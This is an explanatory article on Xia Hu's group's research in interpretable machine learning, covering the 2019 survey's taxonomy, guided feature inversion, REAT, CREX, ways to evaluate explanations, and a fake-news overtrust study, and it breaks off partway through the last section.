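# Xia Hu's research on interpretable and explainable machine learning

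## What does it mean to explain a model, and how did the 2019 article sort the ways of doing it?

Interpretable machine learning studies how to present a model's behaviour in terms people can understand. A machine-learning model is a program that takes in the features of a case (the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review, a loan applicant's income) and returns a prediction, using rules learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. A person can read the rules of a small model. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of simple units and learns its own internal representation of the data, so its rules are thousands or millions of numerical weights. Such a network may predict very well, but nobody can tell from the weights why one applicant got a loan and another did not.

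Du, Liu and Hu (2020), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, begin with a self-driving car that fails to brake for a stopped firetruck. Both the passengers and the engineers who have to prevent the next crash want to know why. Du and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to present a model's behaviour in terms humans understand, and use "explainability" as a synonym. They expect interpretability to make users more willing to trust and adopt a system, and to help developers find out why a model fails.

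Xia "Ben" Hu (胡侠) led the group behind the article. According to his home page, he took his first two degrees at Beihang University and his doctorate at Arizona State University under Huan Liu, then worked at Texas A&M University before moving to Rice University. At Texas A&M he ran the DATA Lab, which worked on interpretable machine learning and on automated machine learning, meaning software, such as the lab's AutoKeras package, that chooses and tunes a model for its user. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded some of the group's research through its explainable-AI programme. By January 2026 Hu was assistant director and leading scientist at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to a lecture notice from Hefei University of Technology (HFUT, *学术报告*, 2026). His two co-authors were his doctoral students. Mengnan Du, the first author, now teaches at the Chinese University of Hong Kong,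 Shenzhen, and Ninghao Liu teaches at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University.

The three posted a preprint in July 2018. *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, published the finished review online in December 2019 and in print in January 2020, so some citations give 2019 and others 2020.

### Two distinctions and three lines of research

Du and colleagues sort the field by two distinctions. One is when the interpretability arises. A model is intrinsically interpretable if people can read its structure directly, as with a small decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a linear formula. A post-hoc explanation uses a second model or procedure to explain a model that has already been trained. Du and colleagues see a trade-off between the two. The structure of an intrinsically interpretable model provides an exact explanation, but the model may predict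 somewhat less accurately, while a post-hoc method leaves the original model's accuracy unchanged but only approximates how it works. An explanation's faithfulness, or fidelity, is how well it matches the way the model actually reached its output.

The other distinction is scope. A global explanation covers what the whole model has learned, which for a deep network means working out what the units in its middle layers represent. A local explanation covers a single prediction, usually by stating how much each feature of that input contributed to it. According to the article, global interpretability helps people trust a model, and local interpretability helps them trust a prediction.

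The two distinctions together give four categories, but Du and colleagues sort the research into three lines because they treat global and local intrinsically interpretable models as one. The other two are post-hoc global explanation and post-hoc local explanation.

### Models that people can read directly

The most direct way to get a readable model is to constrain it during training. A sparsity constraint pushes the model to use few features. A monotonicity constraint lets a feature move the prediction in only one direction, so a higher income, for example, can never lower an applicant's predicted chance of repaying. Pruning simplifies a decision tree by replacing branches with single leaves.

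Other constraints are meant to give the parts of a network a meaning. A convolutional neural network, the usual kind for images at the time, slides small pattern detectors called filters across a picture. The article describes a variant in which an extra term in the training objective pushes the filters in the upper layers towards representing recognisable natural objects. Capsule networks group units so that their joint output can represent properties such as an object's position and pose. Du and colleagues warn that such constraints often reduce accuracy somewhat.

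Mimic learning is meant to avoid most of that loss of accuracy. A researcher first trains an opaque model, then trains a simple one, typically a decision tree, to reproduce its outputs. If the match is close enough, the tree predicts about as well as the original, and a person can follow each prediction from root to leaf. The tree can also overfit, matching the examples it was trained on but few others. One project in the review counters this with active learning, in which the training procedure selects more inputs and labels them with the original network's outputs. Although mimic learning starts from a trained black box, as post-hoc methods do, it produces a readable model that can make predictions itself, and Du and colleagues count it as intrinsic.

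Some models are intrinsically interpretable one prediction at a time, and the article's main example is models with attention. An attention mechanism assigns a weight to each part of the input at each step of the output. In image captioning, a convolutional network encodes the picture, then a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences one item at a time, produces the caption word by word. The attention weights change with each word. Plotting them over the picture indicates which region counted most when the model produced "dog" and which when it produced "grass". In machine translation, the same kind of plot links each word of the translation to words of the original sentence.

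### Explaining a trained model as a whole

How to explain a finished model globally depends on where its features come from. In what Du and colleagues call traditional machine learning, people design the features by hand. Each feature already means something, so the explanation is a feature importance score, which measures how much the feature matters to the model.

Permutation feature importance computes such a score without looking inside the model. It needs only the trained model and a test set:

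1. Measure the model's accuracy on the test set. Call it *p*.
2. Shuffle the values of one feature among the test cases, leaving everything else in place, and measure the accuracy again.
3. Restore that feature and do the same with the next, until every feature has had its turn.
4. Rank the features by how far accuracy fell below *p*.

Suppose a loan model has an accuracy of 0.90. Shuffling the incomes among applicants lowers its accuracy to 0.70. Restoring the incomes and shuffling the ages instead lowers it to 0.88. The importance of income is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, and that of age is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. By this measure, income is ten times as important to the model's accuracy as age.

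Du and colleagues like the method because it works for nearly any model with hand-made features, runs efficiently and does not require putting the features on a common scale. Hu's February 2020 lecture slides, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe a variant that retrains the model after each shuffle, a step the printed article does not include. Without retraining, the score reflects how much this particular model depends on income, whereas the variant's score reflects how well a new model could predict without income, perhaps by using a related feature such as occupation.

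Some importance scores come from inside the model. A linear model's weights can serve as scores, but only if the features share a scale. Switching income from dollars to thousands of dollars multiplies its weight by a thousand without changing the predictions. Very long lists of weights are also hard to understand. For ensembles, which combine many decision trees, Du and colleagues list three measures of a feature's importance: the total accuracy gained where trees split on it, the share of cases to which those splits apply, and the number of splits.

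A deep network makes its own features, and nobody has labelled them. Explaining it globally therefore means finding out what its individual units respond to. For image networks the article gives pride of place to activation maximization, which looks for the input that excites a chosen unit most:

$$x^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_x \; f_l(x) - R(x)$$

Here *x* is an image, *f<sub>l</sub>*(*x*) is the activation (the numerical output) of the chosen unit in layer *l*, and *R*(*x*) is a regularizer, a penalty on images with unwanted properties. The search starts from random noise. At each step, the computer works out how a small change in each pixel would alter the activation, then adjusts the pixels to raise it while keeping the penalty low. The final image, *x*\*, shows what the unit detects.

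The penalty matters because there are vastly many possible images and nearly all of them are meaningless. Without a good regularizer, the search often ends on a noisy, unrecognisable pattern that still strongly activates the unit. Du and colleagues call such results artifacts. Researchers first tried hand-made remedies, such as blurring the image between steps or penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. A stronger remedy uses a generative network, which turns a short code of numbers into a realistic image. Searching over these codes instead of pixels produces markedly better pictures.

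The article draws several findings about image networks from such pictures. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, units in the lower layers detect corners and textures, those in the middle layers detect parts such as faces and legs, and those near the top respond to whole objects or scenes. One unit can respond to quite different images that share a concept. For example, a face unit may respond to both human and animal faces. The network also represents objects using parts that several categories share.

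Recurrent networks for text call for a different technique, in which researchers look up the real words or characters that activate a unit most. In a model that predicts text one character at a time, most units had no identifiable meaning, but a few tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of the line. In one multi-layer language model, the lower layers held information about syntax that did not depend on context, while the higher layers held enough context-dependent meaning to tell apart two senses of the same word.

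### Explaining a single prediction

Most post-hoc local methods produce an attribution, a score for each feature's contribution to one prediction. When the input is an image, researchers usually show the scores as a heatmap over the pixels, called a saliency map. Some of these methods are model-agnostic, meaning they need only the model's inputs and outputs. This is convenient, but Du and colleagues warn that a method that doesn't examine the model's internal workings cannot guarantee a faithful account of them.

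Local approximation assumes that a very complicated model behaves simply near any one input. The best-known version, LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, creates many slightly altered copies of the input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a sparse linear model to those results and uses its weights as the attribution. The linear model only has to match the original near that input, but it fits poorly if the original is strongly nonlinear even there. The same three researchers later replaced the linear model with if-then rules, and Du and colleagues report that these rules often hold for other inputs as well.

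Perturbation methods change a feature and measure how far the prediction moves. Few models accept an input with a missing feature, so the usual substitute for deletion is occlusion, which overwrites the feature with a neutral value such as grey for a pixel or zero for a word's numerical code. But the replacement may itself affect the prediction. A green patch over part of a photograph can push an image classifier towards "grass", and the resulting score then reflects the patch as well as what it covered. Perturbation can also require a lot of computation. Altering each pixel of a 224 by 224 image in turn means running the model 50,176 times.

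Access to the inside of a deep network allows methods that need much less computation, only a few passes through the network. Back-propagation, the procedure that computes gradients when a network learns, can also compute how sensitive an output is to every input pixel at once. The simplest method uses that gradient as the attribution, assuming that a larger gradient means a more relevant pixel. Variants discard the negative gradients, or pass the final score back through the layers as "relevance" until it reaches the input. Du and colleagues find the results heuristic and often noisy, with irrelevant pixels highlighted.

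Mask perturbation also hides parts of the input, but it hides many at once. It uses gradient descent to optimise a mask, the pattern of what to hide and what to keep. This takes hundreds of passes per image and again needs regularizers to prevent artifacts. Another group trained a separate network to predict the mask, so each explanation takes only one pass after the initial training.

Back-propagation and perturbation both score the input without using what the middle layers have computed about it. Du and colleagues address this with methods that use these deep representations. Their two examples, both from their own group, are guided feature inversion for images and an additive decomposition for recurrent networks, later known as REAT, that splits a prediction into one contribution per word. They argue that the middle layers also act as a strong regularizer, keeping the explanation consistent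 with how the network behaves on ordinary inputs.

### Uses, and two unsolved problems

The article gives three uses for explanations. They can validate a model by revealing whether it relies on proper evidence or on a bias in its training data. In one study, attributions for three question-answering models showed that the models often ignored the important words of a question and relied on irrelevant ones. Explanations can also help debug a model after a strange failure, for example when somebody has crafted an input to fool it. Finally, they can reveal facts about the world. A rule-based model of pneumonia patients contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Du and colleagues write that the pattern was real because patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment.

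The first of the two challenges Du and colleagues name is designing the methods, especially post-hoc ones. An explanation can make sense to a person even though the model works in a different way. Making explanations more faithful to the model does not fully solve this problem, because a faithful explanation can still describe how the model behaves on inputs it would never meet in practice. Activation maximization can produce a nonsense image. A perturbation can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, and the model's reaction to it may reveal little about how it handles real photographs. They call explanation and artifacts "two sides of the same coin", and want methods to explain only how the model behaves under normal operating conditions.

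The other challenge is evaluation. There is no agreed measure of interpretability for intrinsically interpretable models, so there is no obvious way to tell whether a readable list of topics explains more than a set of attention weights in a film recommender. Du and colleagues point to three kinds of test proposed by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. Application-grounded tests use people doing the real task, human-grounded tests use lay participants doing simpler tasks, and functionally grounded tests use a computed stand-in measure instead of people. The tests differ in validity and cost, and the choice depends on the task.

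Post-hoc explanations also need a test of faithfulness to the model, which Du and colleagues say the literature often leaves out. If a saliency map for "elephant" highlights the sky, either the network uses the sky or the explanation method has failed, and the map alone is not enough to tell which. Hu's lecture slides also distinguish fidelity to the model from "persuasibility", which is how easily people can understand an explanation. One check on persuasibility compares the highlighted words with the rationale, the part of the text that a human expert has marked as the proper grounds for the decision. An explanation that matches the rationale can still misdescribe the model.

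### The refused mortgage

Even a faithful attribution may be of little use to the person the decision affects. Du and colleagues concede that researchers have mostly designed explanations to suit their own intuitions. A long vector of importance scores helps a developer debug a model but overwhelms ordinary users. Drawing largely on Tim Miller's survey of social-science work, they call for four kinds of explanation better suited to these users. They illustrate each kind with the example of a mortgage applicant whom a model has rejected.

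A contrastive explanation answers the question "Why Q rather than R?" A mortgage applicant may ask why her neighbour was approved and she was not, in which case R is a real event. If she asks only why her own application failed, Du and colleagues interpret this as an implied comparison with an application that would have succeeded, and the answer is a counterfactual explanation. In both cases, they propose computing one attribution for the refused application and another for the successful one, real or imagined, and comparing the scores. To construct the imagined case, they suggest using adversarial perturbation, which searches for a change to the input that alters the model's output. The applicant might then learn that her income and credit history are both weaker than her neighbour's, or that the bank would have approved her if her income had risen from *x* to *y*. Du and colleagues recommend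 finding several contrast cases, so that she has more than one reason to consider.

Selective explanations leave out most of the causes. The applicant wants perhaps the top two reasons, such as a poor credit history and too little income for her debts, rather than the weight of every field on the form.

A credible explanation fits what people already know about the subject. If the top two reasons were "single" and "left education after high school", the applicant would have less cause to believe them. The explanation might be wrong about the model, or the model might really base its decisions on marital status, in which case the explanation is accurate and the model needs fixing.

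The content and form of a conversational explanation should depend on the social setting, especially on who is asking. For a lay applicant, Du and colleagues suggest words rather than charts.

The 2019 article places all four at the end of a sequence that runs from easier tasks to harder ones. According to the article, the field was still producing explanations for researchers and first had to make them more faithful and accurate. The next step was to use them to help models generalize better to new data, and only after that could the field build explanations for everyone else.

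## How do the group's own methods explain a deep network's prediction?

The group's two methods for explaining a prediction from what a network's middle layers compute are guided feature inversion, for images, and REAT, for text. Du, Liu and Hu developed guided feature inversion with Qingquan Song, and REAT with Fan Yang and Shuiwang Ji. Both methods are now of historical interest, since they were designed for the image and text networks of 2018 and 2019.

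### Guided feature inversion

Feature inversion reconstructs an image from the numbers that one layer of a network computes from it. Earlier researchers found that reconstructions from the first layers keep almost all of the picture's detail, while those from the last layers keep little more than a rough shape. Du, Liu and colleagues (2018) infer in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion* that the network gradually filters out whatever is irrelevant to its task, so a reconstruction from a late layer should show what the network kept. However, comparing the reconstruction with the original pixel by pixel gives a noisy map in which neighbouring pixels of similar colour can get very different scores.

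Du and colleagues therefore allow only reconstructions that blend the original image *x* with a blurred copy *p*. A mask *m* holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets the proportions:

$$\Phi(m) = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot p$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the original and 120 in the blurred copy, a mask value of 0.75 gives 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 120 = 180. The blur comes from Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, who looked for the smallest region to blur that would make the network's score for an object collapse. Du and colleagues look for the smallest region to keep sharp so that a late layer *l* still computes nearly the same numbers *f<sub>l</sub>*:

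$$\min_m \; \lVert f_l(\Phi(m)) - f_l(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{mean}(m)$$

Keeping the whole image sharp makes the first term zero but maximizes the second. The best compromise is a mask that keeps only the regions that affect the layer's output. The method uses the last pooling layer before the fully connected ones, because the fully connected layers discard information about where things are.

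This first mask covers every object in the foreground. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra it highlights both animals. A second stage brings in the rest of the network, up to the probability *f<sub>c</sub>* that it gives to a chosen class *c*. It uses a second blend, Φ<sub>bg</sub>, which is sharp wherever Φ is blurred, and adjusts the mask to minimise

$$-f_c(\Phi(m)) + f_c(\Phi_{bg}(m)) + \text{penalty}$$

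The first two terms are lowest when the network can recognise the class from the region inside the mask but not from the rest of the picture. This stage produced separate maps for the elephant and the zebra, even though the network gave "zebra" a probability of only 0.2%.

If the search can set every pixel of the mask freely, it tends to find artifacts. Fong and Vedaldi show one mask that added structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and another that put sharp marks in the sky instead of removing the pole the network had recognised. To reduce these artifacts, they used a coarse mask, small random shifts and a penalty on abrupt changes. Du and colleagues report that such smoothing helped only to a limited extent in their preliminary experiments.

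They build the mask from the network's own channels instead. A channel is the grid of outputs that one filter produces as it slides across the image. In VGG-19, the network used for most of the experiments, the layer just before the last pooling layer has 512 channels of 14 by 14 values. Channels this high in the network often respond to recognisable parts and roughly preserve their locations. The mask is a weighted sum of the channels, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and enlarged to the size of the image. The weights cannot be negative, and a penalty on their total replaces the penalty on the mask's area, which should leave only a few channels in use.

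The search then sets 512 numbers instead of 50,176. It can only produce shapes that the network's responses to this picture can form, so it cannot produce a fine adversarial speckle. Grad-CAM, a well-known method from 2017, also adds up weighted channels, but it takes the weights from gradients. Du and colleagues find them by optimisation, with ten steps in the first stage and seventy in the second. On a graphics processor, this took about 8 seconds per image for VGG-19 and just under 5 seconds for the smaller AlexNet.

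### What the image tests measured

The main test was object localization on the ImageNet validation set, where people have drawn boxes around the objects. Du and colleagues thresholded each saliency map and drew the tightest box around what remained. They counted a success if its overlap with a human-drawn box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

Guided feature inversion failed on 38.2% of the images, compared with 41.7% for plain gradients and 43.2% for Fong and Vedaldi's mask. The method in Dabkowski and Gal's *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) had the lowest rate, 36.9%. It used a mask-predicting network that was trained on 250,000 images and could explain more than a hundred images a second.

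These gaps are less informative than they seem. Du and colleagues copied the older methods' error rates from Fong and Vedaldi. Dabkowski and Gal reuse the same rates and state that they are for a different network, GoogLeNet. They also list two methods missing from Du and colleagues' table, with errors of 38.7% and 39.0%. Including these reduces the lead over the older methods from three and a half points to half a point. The choice of layer affected the error far more. Taking the channels from the next pooling layer raised the error of guided feature inversion from 38.2% to 43.7%, and using an earlier pooling layer raised it to 54.0%.

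In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside a box around an object of the right class. On the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC07, which often contain several kinds of object, guided feature inversion scored 0.547 and Grad-CAM 0.550. Plain gradients scored 0.531, and always pointing at the centre of the image scored 0.483.

Agreement with human-drawn boxes does not measure faithfulness, because the boxes mark where the object is, while a faithful map has to show what the network used. Dabkowski and Gal tested a box covering the middle half of every image, which involves no network, and its error of 46.3% was lower than that of two published explanation methods. A faithful map can also fail the test. Fong and Vedaldi found that in one picture labelled "chocolate sauce", blurring the spoon lowered the network's score more than blurring the jar of sauce did. A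 map that correctly highlighted the spoon would count as an error if the box was around the jar. For this reason, Fong and Vedaldi did not expect their method, which looks for the smallest decisive region, to do especially well at localization.

Du and colleagues also test their method on an adversarial image, one altered imperceptibly to fool the network. The network labelled the original "trailer truck" with 95.8% confidence, but labelled the altered version "container ship". The method's map for "trailer truck" still highlighted the truck in the altered image, which Du and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. However, the test used only one image, and a map for the correct label doesn't explain why the network chose the wrong one.

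### REAT: dividing a prediction among words

A recurrent network keeps a running summary of the text in a list of numbers called the hidden state. After the last word, *T*, it multiplies the final state *h<sub>T</sub>* by a row of weights *W<sub>c</sub>* to get a raw score for class *c*, then converts all the classes' raw scores into probabilities. In *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (2019), Du, Liu and colleagues divide the raw score among the words.

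The obvious way is to credit each word with the change in the state when the network processes it, *W<sub>c</sub>*(*h<sub>t</sub>* − *h<sub>t−1</sub>*). The changes add up to the final state, so the word scores add up to the raw score. But this naive version assumes that the network carries everything forward from one word to the next. Many recurrent networks contain gates, which the network computes afresh at each word and which scale down what it has stored. Du and colleagues write the update as

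$$h_t = \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1} + e_t$$

where the forgetting factor *α<sub>t</sub>* is the fraction of the old state that survives word *t*, and *e<sub>t</sub>* is the new evidence added at that word. For a text of three words and a starting state of zero, substituting each line into the next gives

$$h_3 = e_3 + \alpha_3 \odot e_2 + \alpha_3 \odot \alpha_2 \odot e_1$$

Each word's evidence is therefore reduced by every forgetting factor that comes after it. Since *e<sub>t</sub>* is whatever remains after subtracting the surviving part of the old state, the general score for word *t* needs only the states and the factors:

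$$S_t = W_c\,(\alpha_T \odot \cdots \odot \alpha_{t+1} \odot e_t), \qquad e_t = h_t - \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1}$$

An example in which the hidden state is a single number shows how much this changes. The output weight is 1, the starting state is 0, and the states after the three words are 0.8, −0.2 and 0.8. Both *α*<sub>2</sub> and *α*<sub>3</sub> are 0.5. The new evidence at the second word is −0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.6, and half of it, −0.3, remains after the third word.

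| Word | State after the word | New evidence | Fraction surviving to the end | REAT score | Naive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Sum | | | | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The naive version gives the first word almost as much importance as the third. REAT gives the third word more than four times as much importance as the first, because the network had lost most of the first word's contribution by the end.

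Both columns add up to 0.8, and so would the scores for any other value of *α*. Setting both factors to zero gives 0, 0 and 0.8, which assigns the whole prediction to the last word. Additivity alone therefore cannot show that an explanation is faithful. Sarpong and Commey (2026) call this property completeness. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, they list it as one of several properties that an attribution method may satisfy, and argue that no such method is free of assumptions. The argument for REAT must instead be that it uses the network's own forgetting factors.

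### Where the decomposition is exact and where it isn't

For a gated recurrent unit (GRU), the factor *α* is one of the network's gates, so the formula matches the network's arithmetic exactly. A bidirectional GRU runs one GRU forwards through the text and another backwards, and REAT applies the formula to each.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) has a separate memory, the cell state, which follows the update rule. But the prediction depends on a hidden state, which the network computes from the cell state using a nonlinear function and another gate. Du and colleagues ignore the nonlinear function and derive an approximate *α* from the gates. This *α* includes a ratio of two gate values and can exceed 1, in which case it is no longer a surviving fraction. The scores add up exactly for any *α*, so checking their sum does not show that the split is approximate.

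The same difficulty arises in newer recurrent designs. In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) unroll the gated updates of Mamba, a recent language-model architecture, to measure how much each token (a word or piece of a word) contributes to later ones. A nonlinear function again prevents them from separating the tokens' contributions exactly, so they either use an approximation or remove the function and retrain the model.

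Murdoch and Szlam (2017) introduced a method of this kind before REAT, in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*. They first measured contributions by the differences between states, but this gave many false positives, so they weighted the contributions by the forget gates. To check the scores, they used them to extract phrases and built a simple pattern-matching program from those phrases. On questions about films, the program answered 74.3% correctly with the gate-weighted scores and 69.4% with the simple differences, compared with 80.1% for the LSTM itself. REAT extended the approach to GRUs and bidirectional networks.

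Even the exact version has trouble with context. The gates and the new evidence at each word depend on earlier words, so a word's score partly reflects those words. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) demonstrate this effect in four other methods with the phrase "used to be my favorite". All four scored "favorite" as negative or neutral, although the word is strongly positive on its own. Their alternative, contextual decomposition, separates a phrase's own contribution from contributions that involve the surrounding words. It scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

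Du and colleagues present phrase scores as one of REAT's advantages, and illustrate the need for them with "not dislike", where "not" reverses the meaning of the next word. Yet their phrase formula reduces to the sum of the word scores. In the worked example, the phrase formed by the first two words scores (−0.2 − 0) × 0.5 = −0.1, which is the sum of their individual scores, 0.2 and −0.3. A phrase score therefore summarises the word scores without isolating the effect of combining the words.

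### Testing REAT

Du and colleagues tested faithfulness on 142 film-review texts, each with two parts joined by "but". They deleted the part that each method identified as contributing more to the prediction and measured the average drop in the predicted probability. They avoided deleting single words because doing so can lower the probability merely by breaking the grammar.

| Network | REAT | Naive version | Best baseline |
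|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.311 | 0.213 | 0.301 (gradient times input) |
| LSTM | 0.318 | 0.207 | 0.253 (integrated gradients) |
| Bidirectional GRU | 0.196 | 0.114 | 0.178 (gradient times input) |

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient for each word by the word's numerical code. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. REAT performed best on all three networks, and it clearly outperformed the naive version, which supports taking forgetting into account. On the GRU, it beat the best baseline by only 0.010.

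The test is also narrow, because each method chooses between only two parts of a text. The part after "but" often contains a review's verdict, and forgetting factors below 1 shrink the scores of earlier words, which may make REAT more likely to choose that part. Always deleting the second part would have been an informative baseline, but Du and colleagues didn't include it. They also left out the methods of Murdoch and his co-authors, which they call the most similar to their own, on the grounds that those work only for LSTMs, even though one of the three networks tested was an LSTM.

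A stricter check uses a task whose correct explanation is known in advance. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) describes tiny LSTMs that add or subtract two numbers in a sequence. A faithful method should give almost all the credit to those two positions. Some of the methods tested did so.

Du and colleagues also compared the methods on whether their scores make sense to people. They collected 78 film reviews and 99 Yelp reviews that contained both a positive and a negative adjective from published word lists. A method matched if it gave the positive adjective the higher contribution to a positive prediction. REAT matched in 84% to 93% of cases, depending on the network and the dataset. It ranked first in five of the six combinations, tying with the naive version in one of them. In the sixth, the naive version beat it by 92.3% to 88.5%. But the networks misclassified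 nearly a fifth of the film reviews, so even a perfectly faithful method would probably produce some mismatches.

Tests on one such misjudgement give more direct evidence for REAT. The LSTM classified a review calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative with 99.97% confidence, and REAT gave "terribly" the largest contribution to that prediction. When Du and colleagues replaced the word with "extremely", the prediction changed to positive with 81.29% confidence. With "very", it was positive with 99.53% confidence. In another review, changing "extremely effective" to "terribly effective" turned a 99.74% positive prediction into a 99.00% negative one.

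These substitutions test the explanation against the network's behaviour rather than a reader's expectations, though Du and colleagues report only a handful. The researchers suggest two causes for the error. The network represented each word with the same numerical code in every context, and "terribly" appeared only a few times in the training data, so the network probably never learned that it can mean "very".

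## What did the group do next with explanations?

REAT could show that an LSTM had misread the word "terribly", but it did not change the LSTM. The group's next method, CREX, uses explanations during training to change what a network relies on. In other papers, the group studied how to judge explanations, whether they help people, how to compute them faster, and how to test explanations written by language models. Hu co-authored all these papers but was not first author on any of them.

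### Training a network to use the right evidence

A network can give the right answer for a bad reason. In *Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization* (2019), Du, Liu and colleagues describe a network that predicted from a review whether a beer looked good. It answered correctly with 99.9% confidence, but it gave a sentence about taste almost as much weight as the one about appearance.

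CREX scores each word by deleting short phrases that contain it and averaging the resulting drops in the predicted probability. In long texts it deletes whole sentences. Training then minimises a sum of three penalties:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{rationale}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{sparse}}$$

*L*<sub>label</sub> is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong class, and the two λs are weights. *L*<sub>rationale</sub> applies to texts in which an expert has marked a rationale. One part of it penalises any importance that falls outside the rationale:

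$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \lVert (1-r)\odot s_c \rVert_1$$

Here *s<sub>c</sub>* lists the word scores for class *c*, *C* is the number of classes, and *r* is 1 for words in the rationale and 0 for the rest. Suppose three words score 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 for "negative", with the opposite signs for "positive", and the expert marked only the first. The penalty is then 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

The other part uses *x*′, a copy of the text without the rationale:

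$$-\,|f_y(x)-f_y(x')| - \alpha\cos(e,u)$$

The first term rewards a large change in the probability of the correct class *y* when the rationale is removed. In the second, *e* contains each remaining word's share of the total importance and *u* contains equal shares, so the term favours giving the remaining words equal importance. For texts without a rationale, *L*<sub>sparse</sub> adds up the sizes of all the word scores, which favours explanations that depend on few words.

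Du and colleagues tested CREX on film reviews (1,500 for training, averaging 794 words) and beer reviews (4,000, averaging 113 words). For the beer reviews, they considered only the beer's appearance. They compared CREX with ordinary training and with a simpler method that adds the same expert rationales to the training set as extra texts. The table gives the film results. Divergence measures the mismatch between explanations and rationales, and the other columns show accuracy in percent. Kaggle and Polarity are two other collections of film reviews, not used in training.

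| Network | Training | Divergence | Original test set | Kaggle | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 2.86 | 93.7 | 74.3 | 60.7 |
| | Rationales as extra texts | 2.52 | 94.0 | 76.5 | 63.1 |
| | CREX | 2.24 | 93.8 | 78.4 | 63.2 |
| LSTM | Ordinary | 2.67 | 93.2 | 73.6 | 62.6 |
| | Rationales as extra texts | 2.45 | 94.2 | 73.9 | 63.2 |
| | CREX | 2.38 | 94.3 | 75.7 | 63.8 |
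| Self-attention | Ordinary | 2.40 | 94.7 | 74.7 | 64.8 |
| | Rationales as extra texts | 2.25 | 93.8 | 75.8 | 65.3 |
| | CREX | 1.91 | 94.5 | 75.2 | 65.7 |

The lower divergence is weak evidence, because CREX trains the network on the same kind of explanation that the measure uses. Accuracy on the outside collections is a better test. CREX beat ordinary training on them every time, by 0.5 to 4.1 points, while accuracy on the original test set hardly changed. But much of the gain came from the rationales themselves. On Polarity, CREX was at most 0.6 points more accurate than the simpler method, and on Kaggle the simpler method was more accurate for the self-attention network.

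Du and colleagues deleted sentences containing words such as "taste" or "aroma" from the beer reviews used for testing, so that a network could no longer rely on those words. On the edited reviews, networks trained with CREX scored 0.2 to 0.8 points higher than those trained normally.

The method doesn't need many rationales. With 500, the convolutional network did about as well on the outside collections as with 1,500. With none, the sparsity penalty alone raised its Kaggle accuracy by 1.4 points. Wrong rationales are more harmful than missing ones, and errors in only a tenth of the marking clearly lowered accuracy.

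### Judging an explanation without an answer key

CREX treats the expert's rationale as the correct explanation. Most tasks have no correct explanation to compare against, and an engineer and a driver may want different explanations of the same self-driving car. In *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019), Yang, Du and Hu propose three criteria for evaluating explanations in such cases.

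Generalizability is whether the knowledge in an explanation holds for new cases. This is easy to measure when the explanation is itself a model, such as a decision tree, because researchers can run the tree on unseen data and count its errors.

The test for fidelity depends on the kind of explanation. For a simple model that imitates a network, researchers usually compare the accuracy of the two, although equally accurate models can make different mistakes. For a saliency map, they hide the highlighted pixels and measure how much the prediction changes.

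Persuasibility depends on the audience. Researchers can use human-drawn boxes and rationales instead of a user study on uncontroversial tasks, but they need a user study where annotators would disagree. Under this scheme, the divergence score for CREX measures persuasibility.

Yang and colleagues arrange the criteria in tiers, with generalizability at the bottom and persuasibility at the top, and suggest combining the results, for example in a weighted sum. With a weighted sum, an unfaithful explanation could still score well by being persuasive. That seems a mistake, because they warn that focusing too much on user satisfaction can produce explanations that persuade people instead of interpreting the system.

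The group acknowledges that the tests have limits. A single heatmap makes no predictions, so its generalizability is hard to measure. Most tests do not establish that a highlighted feature caused the prediction, and none can show whether an explanation is complete. A test that favors familiar explanations may also reject a true one that is new. In medicine, an explanation that conflicts with what doctors know might point to something about a disease that is new to them.

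Researchers are still looking for a better test of explanations. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025) find limitations both in comparing explanations with an ideal one and in measuring how sensitive a model is to the features marked as important. Their framework, AXE, uses neither method, and they report that it can detect "fairwashing", the use of a misleading explanation to make an unfair model look fair.

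### Did explanations help people spot fake news?

The group ran a practical test of persuasibility in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020), by Mohseni, Yang and colleagues. They recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded those who rushed or barely used the interface, which left 201. Each participant went through a queue of news stories, half of them fake, and had to choose 12 true ones to share.

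Participants used one of five versions of the interface:

- no assistant
- an AI assistant that labelled stories true or fake and gave its confidence
- the assistant with a heatmap of the keywords that influenced it
- the assistant with scores for the related articles and their sources
- the assistant with both kinds of explanation

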